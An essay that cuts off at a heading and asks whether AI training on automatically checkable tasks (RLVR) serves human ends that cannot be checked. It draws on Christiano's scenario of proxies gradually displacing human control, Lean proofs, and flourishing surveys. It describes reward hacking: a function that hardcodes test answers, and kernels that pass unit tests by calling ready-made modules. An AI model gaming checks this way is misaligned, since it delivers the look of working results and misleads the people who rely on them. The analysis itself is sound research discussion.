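# Whether checkable subtasks can add up to human ends that cannot be checked

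## What a verifiable reward is, and the argument that it reaches only means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models by having a program check each answer and using the result as the reward. The program might run code against tests, compare a number with the known solution, or pass a proof to a proof checker. No person has to grade the answers, so developers can repeat the check as often as their computing resources allow. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" that developers added to the training of large language models in 2025.

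Nobody has a test suite for the things people want for their own sake, such as friendship, a fair society or a good life. Most of what existing checks do cover, such as working code, matters because of what people do with it. This is why people have worried, since before RLVR, that AI systems will become extremely good at the checkable means while the uncheckable ends fall behind or get pushed aside. The obvious reply is that people have always reached such ends through good means.

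### The training loop

The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published language models. Training with human feedback uses a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preferences to predict which answers they would like. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a fixed function that returned a constant (10 in its runs) for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

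Suppose, for example, that a city housing office wants a function that returns the median of a list of rents, which is the middle value when the rents are sorted. The checker used in training runs three tests. The function must return 2 for the list [3, 1, 2], 5 for [5], and 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4].

1. The model writes a batch of separate attempts at the function. Chance plays a part in how a model produces text, so the attempts differ. Some sort the list first, some forget to, some mishandle lists of even length.
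2. The checker runs every attempt on the three lists. An attempt that gets all of them right earns 1, and any other earns 0.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the batch and adjusts the model's parameters. Attempts like the successful ones become more likely, and attempts like the failures less likely.
4. The loop moves on to the next task.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model to reason at length, using a batch of 16 attempts at each question. The algorithm calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the batch's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the batch's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts at a median function pass, the mean is 0.25, and each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, their rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from that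 question. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a critical failure mode of the method.

The model gets back only a score, with no demonstration of how to compute a median. Training this way can still produce large gains. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero like this without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and its score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In the smaller and earlier Tulu experiment, the gains were mostly in what the checker tested. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on a benchmark of school mathematics problems, while its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8.

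DeepSeek used rule-based checks for some tasks, but learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used these models only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that longer training against them could go wrong. Its report mentions writing as a task for which a reliable check is hard to build.

### From the checker to what people want

The problem in those longer runs is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not want. In the rent example, a function could pass by ignoring arithmetic and returning 2, 5 and 2.5 for the three test lists. Real cases are less crude. *TritonRL* (2025) reports that models asked to write kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, got past the unit tests by calling ready-made PyTorch modules instead.

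The specification is the explicit statement of what a result must satisfy, here "return the median of any list of rents". Three tests check only a sample of those lists. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that some of its coding tasks had too few tests to cover them, and that a reward model trained on the pass-or-fail results gave a better training signal than the raw results did. More tests would also help, and for some programs a formal proof can show that the specification holds for every input.

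Neither tests nor proof will show whether a function meets the intent, which is what the people who set the task want from it, whether or not they have stated it. The housing office wants to know what a typical tenant pays. If its clerks entered missing rents as zero, a correct median function may return a figure that is too low. No test of the function will reveal the problem, because the function does exactly what the specification requires.

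Technical guides to RLVR tend not to distinguish these distances. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names only one remaining failure, answers that pass the check without being correct, but what that includes depends on what "correct" covers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, and also warns of solutions that keep to the letter of the code but miss its spirit. Both statements can be true, since a compiler cannot check the spirit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, has the most careful wording, saying that verifiable rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal".

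A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of what they want. Passing three tests is a proxy for a correct function, and the median rent is a proxy for what a typical tenant pays. Social scientists have long called the trouble with proxies Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. The version in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is that the more decision-makers use an indicator as a target, the less reliably it measures the value it was supposed to represent.

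People want an instrumental goal because it helps to bring about something else, and a terminal goal for its own sake. The office wants the median in order to set a rent subsidy, and the subsidy in order to keep families in their homes, which it wants for the families' sake. It can be hard to tell from someone's behavior which goal is terminal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. Her choice looks the same whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health, but the assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

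Intent isn't necessarily good, either. The office might want a low median so that it can cut the subsidy. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* cites a similar distinction from Cotra, who takes aligning an AI system to mean making it try to do what its designers intend, whether or not that makes the world better.

### Christiano's story of getting what you measure

The best-known account of where proxies might lead is *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thought a slower failure was more likely than the stock picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise and seizes power. Part I of the post is about measurement, and Part II is about AI systems that come to seek influence for themselves and eventually break down all at once. Christiano called these the most important problems *if* people fail to solve intent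 alignment, by which he means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

Part I opens with the example of getting Bob to vote for Alice. Someone with this goal can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for actions that will produce the vote. These methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. But trial and error cannot help Bob work out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because the result arrives too late and is too complicated to learn from in this way. Whoever is helping Bob has to understand why a given action would lead to a good outcome. Data still helps, but knowing what to conclude from it requires some prior understanding.

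Christiano gave five pairs of goals in which the easy one can stand in for the hard one:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making them feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live a good life |
| Lowering reported crime | Preventing crime |
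| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

The goals in the left-hand column are already easier to pursue, and institutions already favour them. Machine learning widens the difference because it can try an enormous number of strategies. He wrote that people now steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. As reasoning developed through trial and error grows stronger, this ordinary human reasoning has relatively less influence, until powerful optimisation of easily measured goals sets society's course.

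People will try to harness this power by building proxies for what they care about, but these proxies will eventually stop measuring it well. Companies will at first make profits by delivering value to consumers, but later mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who hope to do some good with their returns will end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing that they have. The police will reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, but eventually they will do so by hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints and intimidating citizens. Legislation will seem to solve real problems, but eventually only by weakening the public's ability to see whether it has.

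Christiano expected people to notice these abuses and, for a while, to fix them by choosing better proxies and banning the worst tricks. But as the system grew more complicated, unaided human reasoning would eventually be unable to repair it. Repairs would then also rely on trial and error, which needs its own easily measured objective, perhaps one over a longer period, so the same problem would recur in the repair process. In the last stage, large attempts at repair would face the combined opposition of millions of optimisers, each pursuing something simple.

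There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. For a time, people really do get richer. Much of the public vaguely senses that something is wrong, but the populist movements that follow are poorly aimed, and educated people disagree in good faith because the process looks much like familiar corporate lobbying. A state that sharply slows the process falls behind economically and militarily, and looking prosperous is one of the measured goals. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper." Humans gradually lose control over the levers of power, and present human values become one force among many, and not an especially strong one.

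Commenters found the post short on concrete detail. In a later reply beneath *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, he explained that he thought the story did not much depend on whether the AI systems optimised the measured objective, unrelated values that arose in training, or a mixture.

He was writing before the term RLVR existed, and his easy goals are harder to check than whether code passes a unit test. No program can confirm in a second that reported crime has fallen. Passing a unit test is the extreme case of an easy goal, because the check takes so little time and compute that a training run can repeat it over and over.

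### The argument in four premises, and its rival

Applied to RLVR, the worry comes to this.

1. **Verifiable rewards need a cheap, quick check that is hard to fool.** The loop runs the check on every attempt, and training will find whatever holes it has. Karpathy lists an automatic reward among the conditions for a model to "practice" a task at all.
2. **The tasks that have such a check are mostly instrumental.** The standard list in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* runs to mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. Outside the games, people mostly want these results in order to do something with them.
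3. **Terminal goals such as societal flourishing have no such check.** *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which puts forward flourishing metrics of its own, calls the lack of a rigorous and scalable measure "a critical vulnerability".
4. **Combining checked pieces does not by itself carry intent to the whole.** *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores how well an agent carried out its sub-goals separately from whether the user got what they asked for, because an agent can do its part well and still leave the user with nothing. On a larger scale, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds that real decisions depend on vast numbers of interacting variables, and that nobody can assess their effects one at a time.

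The conclusion is that growing skill at checkable tasks need not serve human ends and may displace them. The fourth premise blocks the natural reply that flourishing can't be checked but can be built from parts that can. The four premises are enough to show that this skill need not serve human ends. To show that it may displace them, the argument also needs an assumption from Christiano's story, that measured goals compete with unmeasured ones for money, attention or power, and win.

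In the meantime, developers grade the hard-to-check tasks by weaker means. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the misbehaviour of current models primarily to this grading.

The rival, optimistic view is that people have always reached vague ends through concrete tasks. Cities built sewers without any measure of flourishing. Surveyors could check the gradients and anyone could see whether a pipe leaked, and far fewer children died. Medicine works in the same way, through doses and sterile instruments, and schools teach long division without first settling what an education is for. In each case the intent stayed with the people who chose the tasks, looked at the results and chose again. On this view a tool need not contain the end it serves, and a better tool gives those people more of what they wanted for the same effort. The optimist can accept premise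 4, that checked pieces do not carry intent "by themselves", because people have always been there to choose the pieces and judge the results.

The optimist can also argue that more tasks are becoming checkable. *Engineering as Code* (2026) finds that in software, mathematics and chip design, a structured way of writing down the work made automatic checking possible, which in turn made RLVR effective. It proposes doing the same for the rest of engineering design. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task may look unverifiable today as much because of current models as because of the task itself, and it notes that engineers and researchers already find the tools incredibly useful. DeepSeek-AI expects its methods to work on any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate, however hard the task is for people. If so, every new checker lets people get more done, and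 they still choose the ends they pursue.

The two sides disagree about the fourth premise, specifically about what happens when someone combines the pieces. There are several ways to combine them. One is to pick measurable features of a good outcome, such as income, health and safety, weight each one and reward the total. Another is to reward the steps that usually lead towards a goal, long before anybody can tell whether the goal has been reached. A third is to build a large system from components that have each passed their own tests. A fourth is to split a judgement that is too big to check into smaller questions that people or programs can answer, and work out the verdict from the answers.

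## Whether checkable tasks are only means to other ends

Premise 2 is about what people want, so it doesn't follow from premise 1, which is only about what a training method needs. Some things that people want for their own sake are quite easy to check, so a task can be easy to check without being a mere means.

### What makes a task easy to check

Karpathy (2025) writes in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s, the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over was to ask which ones consisted of following an explicit procedure, such as typing or bookkeeping. For AI, Karpathy argues, the question is now whether anyone can verify the result. A developer no longer has to know how to do the task, only how to recognise a good result. Karpathy's conditions, which Willison quotes, are that the model can start a new attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward.

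The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His five conditions are the first five rows below, and the last row is Karpathy's condition about new attempts.

| | Sorting function | Proof in a formal language | Plan for a patient's back pain | City housing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
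| People agree what a good result is | Yes | Yes, as to whether it is valid | Partly: patients weigh side effects differently | No |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Often, but longer for huge proofs | No, months | No, years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many patients | Only with many cities |
| The check closely tracks quality | With enough tests | Yes, for the statement as written | Loosely: many backs get better anyway | Loosely: rents also move with wages and interest rates |
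| The check ranks results | By speed, among correct ones | No, it passes or fails them | By reported pain | Only once people agree on priorities |
| A new attempt can start from the same point | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The medical plan resembles one of Wei's examples, a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this is good for people in general would take years.

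Wei's law is a rule of thumb, since nobody has measured the proportion. His evidence is that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks. He also notes that a benchmark without those features would struggle to become popular, so this record is good evidence about easy-to-check tasks but contains few hard-to-check ones for comparison. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded its tests on open research problems after its models' scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks became too close to the maximum to be informative.

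Wei points out that people can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key does this for a competition problem, and good test cases do it for code. For a proof, the work is translating it into a form that a computer can check, and this has become much faster. When the mathematician Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, referees spent years on his proof and could not certify all of it. Translating it then took about 20 years of human work, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model had translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

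The same method works less well for the other two columns, because the work done in advance produces a different task. A hospital could write a treatment guideline and have a program compare each plan with it, but a plan can follow the guideline perfectly and still not help the patient's back. A city could have a program confirm that a housing policy stays within budget and that the subsidy formula gives the right amounts. Those checks are fast and useful, but they don't show whether the policy is any good.

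Premise 1 therefore looks sound, though more and more tasks meet it. But none of the conditions in the table depends on why anyone wants the result. The grand terminal goals fail these conditions because they take a long time, depend on many causes and divide opinion, but a smaller end need not have any of these features.

### A means for one person and an end for another

Wei's first examples of tasks that are easy to check are sudoku and crossword puzzles. People do crosswords for the pleasure of solving them, and hardly any of them need the completed grid. The newspaper editor does need it, as a means of printing the solution the next day.

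Whether a goal is instrumental therefore depends on who holds it, not on the task alone. The Yang–Mills problem, another example, asks whether a theory that underpins much of physics has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that many physicists care little about the answer, because the theory already makes predictions that match their data. Mathematicians want the answer anyway. One person can also want something both for its own sake and as a means to something else. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians, describes mathematics both as an object of inquiry in its own right and as a foundation for science and technology.

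This turns premise 2 into the claim that people who ask for checkable results mostly want them for something else. That is surely true of code. Some programmers love an elegant sorting function, but companies pay for one because they have data to sort. The claim is much less obvious for mathematics, and it is usually false for puzzles and games.

The crossword also shows why it is hard to count such cases against the premise. A program that fills in the grid gives the editor everything he wanted but does nothing for the solver, and a checker that looks only at the grid gives the same result in both cases.

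### Means and parts

Some things that people do "for the sake of" an end are not means to it in the ordinary sense. Aristotle wrote that people choose honour, pleasure and understanding for their own sake and also for the sake of happiness, by which he meant living well over a whole life. That sounds inconsistent if "for the sake of" always means "in order to produce".

J. L. Ackrill's 1974 lecture *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* uses golf to distinguish external means from constituents. Buying clubs is an external means, because a golfer does it in order to play and finishes before the round begins. Putting is a constituent, because it is part of playing golf, which can in turn be part of a good holiday. On Ackrill's reading, honour and pleasure are constituents of happiness, so a person can want them both for themselves and for the sake of happiness without contradiction. Other scholars, among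 them Richard Kraut, dispute whether Aristotle thought of happiness as a whole with many parts, but the distinction between external means and constituents doesn't depend on who is right about Aristotle.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask what is lost when something else is substituted. The golfer loses nothing by borrowing a friend's clubs instead of buying her own, but if the friend takes all her putts, she has not played a full round.

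Putting is part of playing golf, and anyone can see at a glance whether a putt has gone in. A checkable result can therefore belong to a constituent of an end. Premise 2 leaves out this possibility, because it classes everything that is not a terminal goal as an instrument. This matters to the larger argument because a society could accumulate excellent means and never do anything good with them, whereas someone who has a constituent of an end already has some of that end.

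But the golfer cares about doing the putting herself. If a machine rolls the ball into the hole, the check passes, but the constituent of the round that she cares about is missing. It also matters who solves a puzzle, raises a child or governs a town. Freedom from pain and a dry house are constituents of living well whoever or whatever provides them, so an AI system can supply them directly. With activities like putting or raising a child, it can at most help people to do them themselves, and a check on the finished result usually won't show who did them.

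### Making a vague end specific

An optimist might hope to avoid the problem by making ends precise enough for a program to check. There is a respectable philosophical account of how people make their ends more precise.

Aristotle said that people deliberate about what is "towards" their ends, not about the ends themselves. Translators often rendered this as "means", which makes practical reasoning sound like engineering. David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976) that the phrase also covers working out what an end consists of. Someone may want a satisfying profession or an amusing evening but have only a vague idea of what that would be. The difficulty is first to describe something achievable that would satisfy the wish. The person can then look for means, and if none will work, go back and look for a better description.

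Henry Richardson developed this into a general theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). On his account, a person specifies an end by adding relevant detail about what, who, when, where or how. The new version must be narrower than the old one, and achieving it must count as achieving the old one. "An evening at the theatre with Anna" can specify "an amusing evening", so long as that evening would be amusing. If the play is dreadful, the person can still judge by the original wish that the plan was a mistake.

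The housing office wants to keep families in their homes, and it might adopt the goal "no family in the scheme receives an eviction order within two years". A program could check this against court records overnight. But a landlord can make life so unpleasant that a family leaves before he goes to court. The family would then have lost its home without an eviction order, so by Richardson's standard the office has found a proxy for its end rather than a more specific version of it.

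The office might try "every family is still at the same address after two years". This deals with the landlord, but it counts a family that happily moves somewhere bigger as a failure. An official rewarded on this measure would have a reason to talk the family out of moving. Adding "unless they wanted to move" fixes the description, but then someone has to find out what the family wanted and whether anyone pressured them. When an end involves other people's reasons, the details that make its description accurate often, though not always, make it harder to check.

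Some ends can be checked completely. A runner who has always wanted to finish a marathon in under four hours can check that with a clock, and the rules of chess define what counts as winning. Achieving these ends consists of meeting a rule, so checking the rule checks the end itself, provided that the right person ran the race or played the game. For most other ends, a description precise enough for a program will leave something out. People need to keep the vague version so they can notice what is missing, because a training run keeps using its original reward until someone changes it.

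### A prevented death and a relieved pain

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that some of the most important things in life seem checkable. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, for example, and a registrar can confirm whether someone has died.

People can easily agree on whether a patient survived, but checking whether a treatment worked may take years. It is also hard to tell whether the treatment prevented a death, because a patient who took a drug and lived might have lived without it. Researchers can give the drug to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then count the deaths in both. This tells them how many deaths the drug prevented on average, but not whose. The result is therefore checkable in the ordinary sense but still makes a poor training signal, for reasons that have nothing to do with whether life is a means or an end. Counting deaths also doesn't settle every case,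 since a dying patient who refuses a ventilator may care more about how she spends her last week than about living longer.

It would be odd to ask a patient in pain what she wants relief *for*. She knows at once whether the pain has stopped, but nobody else can check this as directly. The economics and law of contracts depend on a similar distinction between what one party knows and what a court can verify. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* points out that people can insure themselves against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can enforce only the contract about rain.

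Relief of pain is a clear example of a small, immediate terminal goal, but a program can check only a patient's rating of it. A hospital can ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. The ratings are quick and easy to collect and, in ordinary medicine, a good guide. But a system rewarded for low ratings could do well by making patients reluctant to complain, or by sedating them so heavily that they reported nothing. Measures of wellbeing that rely on people's reports face the same difficulty.

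### What a proof checker settles

Proving a theorem is the best counterexample to the claim that checkable tasks are only means to other ends. Many people want to know mathematical truths for their own sake, and a computer can check a proof more rigorously than it can check almost anything else.

Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to check proofs, treats a mathematical statement as a type, which describes what a program has to produce. A proof of the statement is a program that produces something of that type. Lean's core, called the kernel, checks step by step that the program does this. If the program passes and the kernel has no bug, the proof is valid.

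On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it hoped they would "push the frontier of human knowledge". A day later it withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch: *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Of the remaining 719, 300 (about 42%) had a main result with a Lean proof.

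The other 58% remain difficult to check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. More Lean proofs would address that worry, but two others would remain.

One is whether the formal statement, here the specification, matches the intent. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem. Experts know this and allow for it. Including contradictory assumptions is a more dangerous mistake, because Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. Errors in what a result claims do occur. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more of the manuscripts,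 and that the faults included problems with statements and hypotheses as well as with proofs.

A valid formal proof may also fail to match the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the checker correctly verified a proof, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why that proof works will be reading a different argument.

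The other worry is whether a theorem matters. Lean accepts a proof of "2 + 2 = 4" as readily as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with the results it judged significant enough. People made that judgement, and other people disagreed with it. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas thought the release began a new era. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reported that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, denied that the release advanced mathematics at all.

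Part of this disagreement is about what mathematics is for. In a lecture three days after the release, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people navigate but are not destinations. On his view, failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the solution, and optimising problem-solving alone is now "actively harmful" to mathematics. Some of the manuscripts illustrate the point. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and as a journal editor would have thrown it away.

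Someone who shares Tao's view can still value the checked proof. Mathematicians are working through the Navier–Stokes paper partly because the Lean proof gave them reason to think it worth the effort. Harvard CMSA's summit recommended using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the work. A proof that someone follows and absorbs can be part of understanding, much as a putt is part of a round of golf.

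Someone who has wondered for thirty years whether a conjecture is true may want only the answer, not an understanding of why. A valid proof of a faithfully written statement gives her that answer, and knowing it is an end in itself for her. An automatic check does nearly all the verification with little effort. Somebody still has to read the statement to confirm that it expresses the conjecture, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

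### What is left of premise 2

This person is a counterexample to the claim that checkable tasks are *only* means, and so is the marathon runner. There must be many more. In these cases the end is small, it concerns a single fact or performance, and the person has already decided that it is worth wanting. Flourishing, a fair housing policy and a healthy mathematics are not ends of this kind.

The premise also needs to allow for results that are part of an end rather than a means to it. Relief of pain is part of a good life, so a system that reliably provided it would give people some of what they ultimately want, even though a program can check it only through the patient's report. The strongest defensible version of the premise is that passing an easily run automatic check rarely secures the whole of something people want for its own sake. The result is usually a means to that end or one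 part of it, and someone still has to judge, outside the check, whether it is the right means or part.

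## Whether human flourishing can be measured well enough to reward

Premise 3 is that terminal goals such as a flourishing society have no check that is quick, easy to run and hard to fool. This is weaker than the claim that nobody can measure flourishing. Researchers measure it regularly, and governments pay attention to the results. But a measure can be good enough to inform a government and still be useless as a reward for training an AI system.

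### How researchers measure it

The simplest method is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a variant called Cantril's ladder, people imagine a ladder with the best possible life at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which rung they are on. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts such life evaluations as one of three components of subjective well-being. The others are people's feelings and "eudaimonia", which here roughly means a sense that one's life has meaning and purpose. Nearly 90% of OECD member states now collect data on life satisfaction.

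The largest attempt to measure something broader is *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which defines flourishing as the degree to which all aspects of a person's life are good, including their surroundings. It reports on 202,898 people in 22 countries, with a nationally representative sample in each. The researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years. Their index is the plain average of twelve answers, each from 0 to 10.

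| Domain | What its two questions ask about |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life; usual mood |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether one's activities are worthwhile; whether one understands one's purpose |
| Character | Always promoting good; giving up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Contentment with friendships; whether relationships are as satisfying as one would like |
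| Financial security | Worry about monthly bills; worry about safety, food or housing |

National average flourishing scores ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia. Employees averaged 7.20 and unemployed people 6.51. People who went to religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, against 6.86 for those who never went. Many richer countries did well on financial security but reported less meaning in life than some middle-income ones. The average was flat from ages 18 to 49 and rose afterwards, whereas earlier research had found that life satisfaction dips in middle age. This difference suggests that young adults are doing worse than they used to.

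There is decent evidence that the answers carry information. People who reported abuse in childhood scored 0.34 lower than those who did not, after the researchers adjusted for other childhood circumstances. Japan also scores low on questions with two possible answers, so its low scores don't seem to come only from a habit of choosing the middle of a scale. The twelve answers also tend to rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.77 and 0.96 in every country. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (2026) reports that the single question on life satisfaction correlates more strongly with the wider index than the ladder does.

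Consistent answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a cheerful person may rate everything highly. The character questions seem especially doubtful, since a smug person may be more likely to give herself 10 for always promoting good than someone who thinks hard about her own failings. VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on self-reports, often with one question per concept, and that people may read the same scale differently in different languages. They also left communities and governments out of the index, because cultures agree less about what makes those good. The study's main score therefore covers how individuals are doing and leaves out much of what "a flourishing society" means.

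The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object to measuring flourishing by reported satisfaction, because people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little and say they are content. In his capability approach, Sen instead considers what people are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat more. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and control over one's environment.

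The best-known index from this approach is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person. These are easier to verify than a mood, but they mostly measure what people have achieved and reveal little about what they were free to do. ICECAP-A, a questionnaire health economists use, comes closer to measuring that freedom by asking adults what they are *able* to have in five areas of life, such as independence and attachment, but it again depends on self-reports. Sen doesn't reject self-reports. The OECD quotes a 2009 report he wrote with Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi as finding that "meaningful and reliable data" on subjective well-being are possible.

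### What a flourishing benchmark scores

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from a project directed by the technology company Gloo. Its 1,229 questions cover the six domains in the table above, plus faith and spirituality. Of the 28 language models tested, OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, scored highest, with 72 out of 100.

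Around 70% of the questions have fixed answers, based on the paper's listed shares for each topic, although its text gives a figure above 75%. Many come from existing exams. The health questions, for example, test anatomy, nutrition and professional medicine. For the remaining questions, a model writes advice, and other language models grade it in the role of an expert, such as a financial professional. The graders answer a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is actionable.

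These two kinds of score can differ widely for the same model. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 23% of the health questions with fixed answers right, about what guessing among four options would give, but scored 88% on its written health advice. The corresponding scores for o3 were 78% and 92%. Perhaps everyday advice needs little medical knowledge, or perhaps the graders responded to how sensible the advice sounded. Hilliard and colleagues plan to compare their AI graders with human experts, which would help to decide between these explanations.

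Either way, the benchmark scores what models know and write about flourishing and does not measure how anyone's life goes. The paper acknowledges that finding out whether people flourish because of a model's advice would take a study that follows them over time.

### Why a good measure can be a bad reward

A survey that guides a government can be slow and expensive. It can be wrong about many individuals if its errors cancel out across the population, and most respondents have no reason to distort their answers. A reward must meet much stricter requirements: it has to be inexpensive, quick and hard to game on every attempt.

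Suppose a developer wants to train an assistant to give advice that improves its users' lives. The obvious plan is to let it advise people, ask them later how satisfied they are with their lives, and use their answers as the reward.

Delay is an immediate problem, because advice about a career or a marriage may take years to prove good or bad. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 417.5 days passed between the first two rounds of the Global Flourishing Study. Even that may be too short to detect a real change, because life satisfaction and meaning are fairly stable over one or two years. People also drop out during the wait, and only 62.0% of the first-round participants answered in the second round. In Hong Kong only 23.5% did.

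It is even harder to tell how much the assistant's advice contributed to a user's satisfaction. Her satisfaction also depends on her health, her job, her family and perhaps the weather on the day of the survey, so a single survey answer shows almost nothing about whether a particular piece of advice helped. The developer would have to randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant and compare the groups, as in a drug trial.

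A rough calculation, which is not a published result, shows how large the groups would have to be. Suppose the better version raises life satisfaction by 0.05 points on the 0–10 scale. For comparison, the gap between employees and unemployed people on the flourishing index was 0.69. Suppose also that individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, meaning they typically lie about 2 points from the average.

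1. With *n* people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by about 2 × √(2/*n*). This is its standard error.
2. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors.
3. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives about 16 × (2/0.05)², or 25,600 people in each group.

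The developer would therefore need 51,200 people and at least a year to learn which of two versions is better. A unit test of the median function runs in seconds and gives the same result every time. DeepSeek's training compared 16 attempts at each question. Comparing 16 pieces of advice on a single question, with a separate group of people for each, would take 409,600 people, about twice as many as in the first round of the Global Flourishing Study.

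This overstates the difficulty in one respect. Training can work with very noisy rewards if there are enough of them, so each comparison doesn't have to be conclusive. Researchers can also reduce the noise by adjusting for how satisfied each person was beforehand. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, the number of people needed falls to about 16,400 per group. A company with 100 million users could in principle run almost 2,000 of the original experiments at once, if everybody answered. Sample size alone therefore doesn't rule the plan out, although each experiment would mostly show which version of an assistant was better, and very little about which answer was better for a particular user.

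No amount of money solves the same problem for a whole society. If a country changes its housing law, researchers can't observe what would have happened there under the old one. They can compare the country with its neighbours or bring the law in region by region, and they often learn a lot. But the laws and technologies that people most want to judge tend to affect everyone at once and have effects across borders, and there are only about 200 countries to compare.

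### Disagreement about weights

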